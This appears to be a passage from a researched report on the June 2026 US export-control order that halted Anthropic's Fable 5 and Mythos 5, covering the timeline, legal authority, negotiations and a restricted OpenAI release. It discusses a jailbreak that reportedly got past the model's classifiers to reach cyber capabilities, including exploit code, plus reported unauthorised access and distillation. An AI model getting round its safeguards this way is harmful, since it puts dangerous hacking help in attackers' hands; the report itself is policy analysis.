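Other accounts differ on who approached whom. Axios' sources say Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. Nolan writes that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Both could be true if officials asked for more after Jassy mentioned the problem. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it does not share the details.

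Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Sultan, Nellis and Bensinger, 2026) also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns, but it relies on a single source. Neither report names the other companies, so it is unclear whether they had tested Fable 5 themselves or were repeating what they had heard.

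Amazon had good reason not to want Anthropic's models shut down, because it had invested at least $13 billion in the company and sold access to the models. Amazon is therefore unlikely to have exaggerated the finding to hurt Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

### From the first calls to the shutdown

Times in the table are US Eastern. Anthropic reported the letter's arrival on the record, while most of the other entries rely on unnamed sources.

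| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials, then Bessent, about the jailbreak | People familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | Amazon shares its report, and at least five other companies call officials | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Early Friday 12 June | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An unnamed official, in Axios |
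| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| Friday afternoon | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and colleagues argue that the jailbreak is minor | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Public statement by Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios |

The two sides give different accounts of Friday morning. The unnamed official described hours of talks, and senior White House officials gave Politico a similar account. They said Bessent had warned Amodei on one call that Amodei was making a bad decision. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat to the company before the 90-minute deadline. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the morning discussing a jailbreak without calling it a national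 security threat.

They also disagree about what officials wanted. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The Anthropic source mentioned only a demand to take the models down when speaking to Axios. By the afternoon the difference mattered little in practice, because 90 minutes was probably too short to train and test a new safeguard.

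But Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 voluntarily while it worked on a fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Amodei and his colleagues instead argued that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. They may have been right on every point, but a pause of a few days would have done far less damage than the order did.

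### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Amodei. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting the models to any country or giving them to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not say why the restriction was necessary, though he cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* gives the later date of 13 June because it was already early that morning in India when the letter reached Anthropic.

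The quoted passage did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans. But US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. A customer's American address was therefore not enough, since even a US-based business might employ foreign engineers. Stan (2026) explains in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time.

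Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, writes that the company "chose" to do so. Anthropic's description is more accurate for the evening of 12 June, when it faced criminal penalties and had no way to check the nationality of its users, whose number it put at hundreds of millions. Over the following weeks it could perhaps have built a nationality check or sought licences for selected customers.

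A ban on foreign users was an odd response to a jailbreak of Fable 5, because the same prompts would work for an American criminal. The order dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not block foreign users without also cutting off Americans. Officials may well have expected this, since they had already asked the company to withdraw the models.

### The government's case

The administration did not at first explain its decision officially. The fullest statement of its case was a post on X on Saturday 13 June by Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar and by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes the post in detail.

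According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused because he did not think it was serious. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He said Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and accused it of now putting its consumer product before safety. He denied that the order was connected to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

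The charge of inconsistency has some force. Anthropic had said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, so it had reason to expect officials to take a report of a broken safeguard seriously. But Sacks presented his post as what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account seems to be second-hand, perhaps including the central claim that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak.

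An administration official told Axios that the government singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. The British institute's tests in May offer only weak support for that claim, because Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came from ten attempts by each model.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied publicly on the evening of the order. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already publicly known. It said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company described the technique as essentially asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws, a request security staff make of AI models every day. Because the government had presented its evidence only verbally, Anthropic relied on a written report that it believed was behind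 the order.

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kinds of question that ordinary defenders ask.

Anthropic's best argument is that other models could produce the same results. A jailbreak gives attackers nothing new if it only makes Fable 5 do what GPT-5.5 already does for anyone. When Anthropic (2026) announced Fable 5's return, it said the behaviour fell within the safety margin, meaning routine defensive work that its classifiers block only out of caution.

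This argument covers only the results that Amazon obtained. If the technique reliably got Fable 5 to examine code that the classifiers should have kept from it, an attacker might have tried it on harder targets and found flaws that GPT-5.5 would miss. The published accounts do not show whether anyone tested this before the order. They also contain no report that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to build a working attack, which was the ability that had worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview.

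On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the finding was minor. Officials still had reason to ask what else might get through, and a few days of joint testing would have been a sensible way to find out. Anthropic and the government did this kind of testing after the shutdown.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the order seemed to set. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a commercial model, no developer could release a new frontier model. The company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

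### The suspicion of Chinese access

Officials may have had a further reason that they did not give Anthropic. Albergotti reported, citing one unnamed source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If so, China could use the model against the United States or copy it through distillation. Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved, how it had gained access or how the White House knew.

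Later reports changed the story in ways that the evidence does not clearly support. Nolan's summary says the group used Amazon's jailbreak, which Albergotti's article does not say. Gizmodo concluded that the group was the South Korean company in Project Glasswing. That is plausible but unconfirmed, and Tom's Hardware mentions another leak, in April, when outsiders reached the restricted model using information from a data breach.

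Fear of foreign access would explain why officials used an export control and why Lutnick cited laws about foreign military intelligence. It would explain the shutdown of Fable 5 less well, because the reported concern was about Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak, so if that was a reason for the order, Anthropic had no chance to respond to it.

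### Effects on users and staff

Anthropic's other models remained available, so customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8, then the next-best model, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Customers had had only three days to build anything around Fable 5, so most of them probably lost an improvement they had been looking forward to more than a service they depended on.

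The order also had political effects in US-allied countries, which had done nothing to provoke it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, the Los Angeles Times reports.

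Anthropic's foreign employees could no longer use the company's best models. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher who follows export controls, told Sultan and colleagues that the order "even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic" from research and development. Partners that Anthropic had vetted also lost access to Mythos 5, which they used to find and repair flaws in their software. In their case, the order worked against its apparent purpose by taking away a defensive tool.

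The order came at a terrible time for Anthropic, which had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public. Herrera and Nolan call the controls an "existential threat" to the company. That seems too strong for a suspension that lasted less than three weeks, though nobody knew on 12 June how long it would last.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

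Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, but many specialists say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical solution is known. Anthropic therefore could not have met that condition.

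The government and Anthropic then moved towards a condition that Anthropic could meet. On 18 June Politico reported that they were working on a deal to restore access and on a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, which DW describes as a small group of US cybersecurity firms. Starting with them made sense because Anthropic could identify each of these customers, which it could not do with the public. As a result, Mythos 5, the more dangerous configuration, returned before the one with safeguards.

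The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Fable 5 was offline from the evening of 12 June until 1 July, a little over eighteen days. Bove (2026) gives the length of the halt as two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* gives it as roughly three.

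### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier that recognises and blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It did not train a new underlying model.

With this repair, Anthropic met the demand that Sacks said it had refused, though it still maintained that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. If the company's description is right, the new classifier blocks some useful defensive work to stop a technique that gave attackers no advantage. Future jailbreaks will still have to be found and fixed one at a time.

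Most of the other terms concerned future incidents. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it covers, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on added capability. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific claims to test, though it would not have settled the dispute on its own, because they disagreed about how much capability the technique added.

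Anthropic also promised a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. It said it would give designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities, and it made commitments on testing before release, sharing information and joint research. The government's early access to Mythos had not prevented the order, so the value of these promises depends on whether officials raise their objections before a launch.

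Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. On X, he described the previous two weeks as work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove reports. That goal is much broader than fixing a jailbreak, and it is much harder for a company to know whether it has met it. In 2023, by contrast, the Italian data-protection authority gave OpenAI a numbered list of conditions and a deadline.

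The government kept the right to reimpose the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick had created the licence requirement with a letter that reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon, and the government could restore it just as quickly with another letter.

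## The June 2026 order: legal authority and legitimacy

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to halt Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress and the Commerce Department designed that law for things that people hand or send to each other, such as machines, software and technical drawings. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers a customer who types a question into a hosted model and reads the reply. The provisions Lutnick cited have been public since 16 June 2026, when Bloomberg published his letter to Anthropic, but no judge has ruled on them.

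### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly does this through published lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. BIS can also send one company an is-informed letter, which tells it that a named export needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a public rule.

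The letter to Anthropic was much broader. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to send the models out of the United States, move them between or within foreign countries, or release them to a foreign person in the United States. The letter had no end date and applied until BIS sent another one.

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore approved the form of Lutnick's letter. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. Several departments must take part and consider how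 far other countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect American developers. There must also be a public comment period. Anthropic had released the two models only three days before the letter, so the public cannot have commented on them unless the government had already identified some broader category of AI.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments help review. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but section 4817 has its own interagency process, which his answer did not address.

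Lutnick's other authority was section 744.22 of the export regulations, reproduced in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that they will support the military intelligence of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a further group of countries that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers the intelligence branches of armed forces, while a different section deals with other government spy agencies. BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could apply, but BIS would by default refuse.

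Lutnick applied this rule to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The best argument for a worldwide rule is that a Chinese officer could open an account in the name of a French company, which a rule limited to China would miss. But the officer could just as easily borrow an American identity, and the letter did not restrict Americans.

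### A French engineer in San Francisco

Suppose a French engineer lives in San Francisco on a work visa. She asks Fable 5 to look for mistakes in some code, and Anthropic's servers, also in the United States, send back an answer. Because nothing crosses a border, her request can be an export only under the deemed-export rule, which would treat a release of technology or source code to her as an export to France. If she had a green card, she would not be a foreign person under the law.

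The dispute is over what, if anything, Anthropic releases to the engineer. The weights are the easiest thing to classify as technology. The Biden administration briefly put weights on the control list, in a rule that the Trump administration stopped enforcing and said in May 2025 it would rescind. But the engineer never receives the weights. A control on them would affect a French engineer at Anthropic who works with the model's files. Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

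The answer on the engineer's screen is a better candidate, because Anthropic clearly releases it to her. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, and BIS controls some of the software and equipment used in cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave her instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, its answer might qualify as controlled technology, but an explanation of a bug in her employer's payroll program would not.

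This theory fits some answers, but Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models as a whole. Mayer Brown points out that he did not identify any controlled item the models would help people make. When Anthropic cut the engineer off, the dangerous answers did not yet exist, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a merely possible answer can count as a release. Rozenshtein thinks the government could justify a blanket ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which Anthropic and the government already disputed.

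### Whether using a model releases it

The government could instead argue that letting the engineer use Fable 5 is itself a release of the model. BIS's own past statements are the main obstacle to this argument. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. The engineer gets comments on her code, which reveal almost nothing about how Fable 5 works. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on BIS's website.

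Congress seems to have shared this view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

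A government lawyer could reply that the old opinions dealt with ordinary software, and that a frontier model matters because of what it can do. A remote user can benefit from much of that capability without possessing the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, similarly distinguishes access to a capability from possession of a technology, and says that officials increasingly regard access as a strategically significant transfer. This argument is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker reason to interpret "release" as covering something that BIS had been telling companies since 2009 was not an export.

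The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival developer trains its own model on Fable 5's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this. *Harvard Law Review* responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be the more practical way to copy something valuable. Even so, an engineer who uses Fable 5 to check her code is not distilling it. The risk would justify limits on customers who send suspicious numbers of requests, and Fable 5 already had a classifier to detect distillation.

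The questions are almost the same for a customer in Paris. The model's answer would cross a border, so the government would not need the deemed-export rule, but it would still have to show that the answer contained controlled technology or that the model itself had been exported.

On 15 June, before he could read the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. *Harvard Law Review* had the text when it called that authority "novel and uncertain", and its assessment is probably the better one. The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights. Even there, Lutnick would have had to explain how a French researcher, for example, was connected to Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

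### Published software and free speech

Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published software from export controls, and *Harvard Law Review* considers this a plausible argument for Anthropic. However, Anthropic never published the model. Fable 5's users could not download it, and only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. But the government can claim there was a deemed export only if giving a customer access to Fable 5 releases the model. In that case, Anthropic had already released it to anyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publication.

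The exemption also favours developers that give up control of their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer has a much stronger claim to have published it than Anthropic has with Fable 5. A developer worried about a similar letter could protect itself by publishing the weights, but nobody could then recall them.

The emergency-powers statute that presidents use for sanctions has a related exemption for "informational materials." *Harvard Law Review* describes it as a limit that the export regulations lack. However, section 4817 does not let the Commerce Secretary control anything the exemption describes. Lutnick relied on that section, so the exemption restricts him too. It is uncertain whether the exemption covers a chatbot, because the Treasury applies it to materials that already exist, and Fable 5 generates each answer when a user asks for it.

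The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects on constitutional grounds. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code can be speech protected by the First Amendment. EFF now argues that restricting language models raises the same concerns, especially when the government acts alone and without clear standards. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that the encryption cases settled that the government can control code. Both readings can be right, because the government can restrict protected speech if it has a strong enough reason and fair procedures. On free-speech grounds, the lack of published standards was probably a greater weakness than the decision to restrict software at all.

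### A lawsuit and two letters

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, took these arguments to court on 23 June, when it sued the government in Washington. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company argued that Lutnick had exceeded his statutory powers and that the models' answers were informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and, as The Next Web (2026) reported, signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

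Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She had a point about warning and process, but the government did have some evidence, though weak.

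Legion would have faced a serious obstacle if it had continued its case, because the U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the 2018 Act from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) that govern rulemaking and judicial review. Anthropic had used the APA's ban on "arbitrary and capricious" decisions against the Pentagon in California, but Legion could not have relied on it in the same way. Legion would have had to show that Lutnick clearly exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, which is usually harder than showing that an official reasoned badly.

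Members of Congress asked many of the same questions. On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether he had followed the process in section 4817, but cited the wrong paragraph for the public-comment requirement.

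Kessler addressed some of these points at the July hearing, where members of both parties criticised BIS. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

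Security specialists objected to the order because it deprived them of a tool. On 14 June, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports more than 40 signatories that evening, and the number later passed 100. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Many of them presumably wanted to use Fable 5 in their own work, but they also had long experience judging such claims. The government met their immediate demand on 30 June. Their other proposals, which Defense One (2026) lists, included a democratic process for making AI rules and "appropriate time given to remediate" before enforcement. Kessler's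 answer to Self suggests that BIS was in no hurry to adopt them.

### Speed, secrecy and evidence

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless defends the order as a precaution, arguing that if officials believed a jailbreak gave foreigners access to dangerous skills, they were right to stop the export first and debate the technical details later. Hoefer adds that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. These are good arguments for a short emergency suspension, but they do not explain why the order had no end date.

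Officials also had reasons to keep some of their evidence secret. Publishing the jailbreak would have taught it to attackers, and if the government had intelligence that a China-linked group was using Mythos, disclosing it could have exposed the source. But Lutnick could still have described the concern in general terms or given Anthropic a written account in confidence. Instead, officials presented their evidence to the company verbally. The four House members even offered to attend a classified briefing.

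Responding to reports about Amazon's warning, Kessler insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. A government evaluation would be a much better basis for the order than a rival's word, but S&P Global's account of the hearing doesn't include the evaluation's findings or date.

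The jailbreak may have been somewhat more serious than Anthropic first suggested. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify flaws and also to write code showing how to exploit them. The law firm had represented Legion against the government, so it had little reason to exaggerate this. It also writes that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could produce the same results in Anthropic's tests. If so, the finding was a poor reason for an emergency order, unless officials had other evidence that the same technique could unlock much more.

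### Whether a narrower order would have worked

Lutnick could have limited the licence requirement to the countries in the rule he cited. Some users would have disguised their location, but the order would have matched its stated purpose far better. He could also have let Anthropic's foreign staff keep working, including any who were trying to fix the jailbreak, or set a deadline of a few days for blocking it.

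He adopted some of these limits two weeks later. In a letter on 26 June, he let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his explanation that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not extend these exceptions to Fable 5. New safeguards may have been in place by then, but exempting Anthropic's foreign employees did not obviously require any.

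The original order was also hard for customers to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company might have to check every internal tool and automated agent that sent requests to a restricted model, in case a foreign employee could reach the model indirectly. A determined attacker could still use other models. The open letter's signatories said that Kimi, an open Chinese model, had similar abilities, and an American licence requirement for Claude would not restrict access to Kimi.

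### Equal treatment and the dispute with the Pentagon

No other developer received a comparable order, although the House members and the security specialists suggested that rival models had overlapping abilities. Hoefer describes two standards the government could have applied. It could have judged whether a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, or only whether the model has a sensitive capability. If Lutnick used the second, broader standard, it is hard to see why GPT-5.5 received no order. The first would have required evidence that the jailbreak unlocked something other models could not do. An official told reporters that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, but the government published no comparison.

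The government's existing dispute with Anthropic made the order harder to accept. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* says the Pentagon had never used that label on an American company before. EFF estimates that the sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if no court had intervened.

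Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two designations in court. A California judge blocked one, provisionally in March and permanently in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington left the other in force. EFF's statement in June that a court had stopped the sanctions from taking effect was therefore only partly right.

Several facts support the suspicion that the export order was another punishment. The administration had already penalised Anthropic in a way that one judge considered retaliatory, and it reportedly had no plans to control rival models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing of Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." Spencer Fane also finds it telling that Lutnick addressed his letter lifting the controls to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to its chief executive,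 Dario Amodei, whom the administration had criticised. This is weak evidence, since Brown may have been leading the technical talks.

But a different department issued the export order, after a specific warning from a company with a large stake in Anthropic. The government negotiated daily and restored access within three weeks, which would be strange if it wanted to cripple Anthropic, but not if it wanted to make the company more obedient. David Sacks, the president's adviser, denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and Hegseth's pleasure at the order does not show that he influenced it. Retaliation is possible but unproven on the public evidence. More likely, the jailbreak alarmed officials, who were less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. Legion's lawsuit might have forced the government to explain itself, but no court reached that point.

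### The lack of another federal power

Defenders of the order can fairly say that Lutnick had few alternatives. No federal statute gave anyone a general power to block the release of a dangerous AI model, and Trump's executive order of 2 June provided only for voluntary testing before release. Amodei himself had argued that month that the government should have the power to block a frontier model if an independent assessment found unacceptable risks, though he also wanted protection against political favouritism.

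The president's emergency economic powers would not have been an obviously better choice. Those powers can cover services, and the Treasury already uses them to bar companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But they are subject to the exemption for informational materials. *Harvard Law Review* argues that an existing emergency order on information technology was also a poor fit because it concerns threats from imports.

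Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route within export law. Once BIS had identified the technical features that worried it, it could have placed them in a temporary control category, 0Y521, and published the control so that all developers knew what the government considered dangerous. This would have taken longer than a letter and could not have dealt with a jailbreak overnight. But BIS could have used a narrow letter for the first few days and published the general control afterwards. Lutnick used export law because he lacked a more suitable power, but that does not give him legal authority that Congress did not grant.

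### Review after the controls ended

In the letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. He reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included informing the government of malicious activity. Spencer Fane objects that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

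A developer can ask BIS for a licence or negotiate, but in both cases the body that imposed the halt also decides whether to end it. An independent court could have reviewed the order against Claude under the limits Congress set in the 2018 Act, but the halt ended a week after Legion sued, and customers got their service back without a ruling. If BIS sends a similar letter to another developer, that company will face the same unanswered questions about BIS's authority.

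At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a supposedly voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order.

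## Restricted releases at the White House's request

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The company kept the model in a restricted preview from 26 June to 9 July. No official issued an order or publicly cited a legal power, and the White House later denied that OpenAI had needed anyone's permission.

### What officials asked of OpenAI

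The White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

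The test results in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly support that comparison. On one cybersecurity benchmark, the flagship version, Sol, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But Anthropic had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not combine them into a complete, working one by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "Critical", the level it later gave GPT-6 Astra.

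The preview also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra cost half as much as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, and performed about as well. That makes the restriction on Terra hard to justify, although all three versions did much better on another hacking benchmark when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

It is not entirely clear who chose the partners. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 companies. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Altman's memo probably describes the government's role better. He also wrote on X that he didn't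 like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. OpenAI may have proposed names for officials to accept or reject, but it did not publish the list.

During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the company permission to proceed (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI began expanding the preview worldwide. The company made the model generally available on 9 July.

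A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This may be correct as a statement of law, but it is an unconvincing description of the previous two weeks, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly told Altman on 24 June that he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6.

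The request probably delayed the public launch by less than thirteen days. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, and said this was partly because it was unsure how people might use the model. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the number of customers to about 20.

### The executive order of 2 June

Three weeks before the request, President Trump had signed an executive order that set out a voluntary procedure for testing models with advanced hacking skills. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves many details for officials to settle:

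| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Consequence in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | Classified benchmarks due within 60 days, by 1 August | The later steps apply to the model |
| Government access for testing | The developer, if it chooses; the order names no single testing agency | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None |
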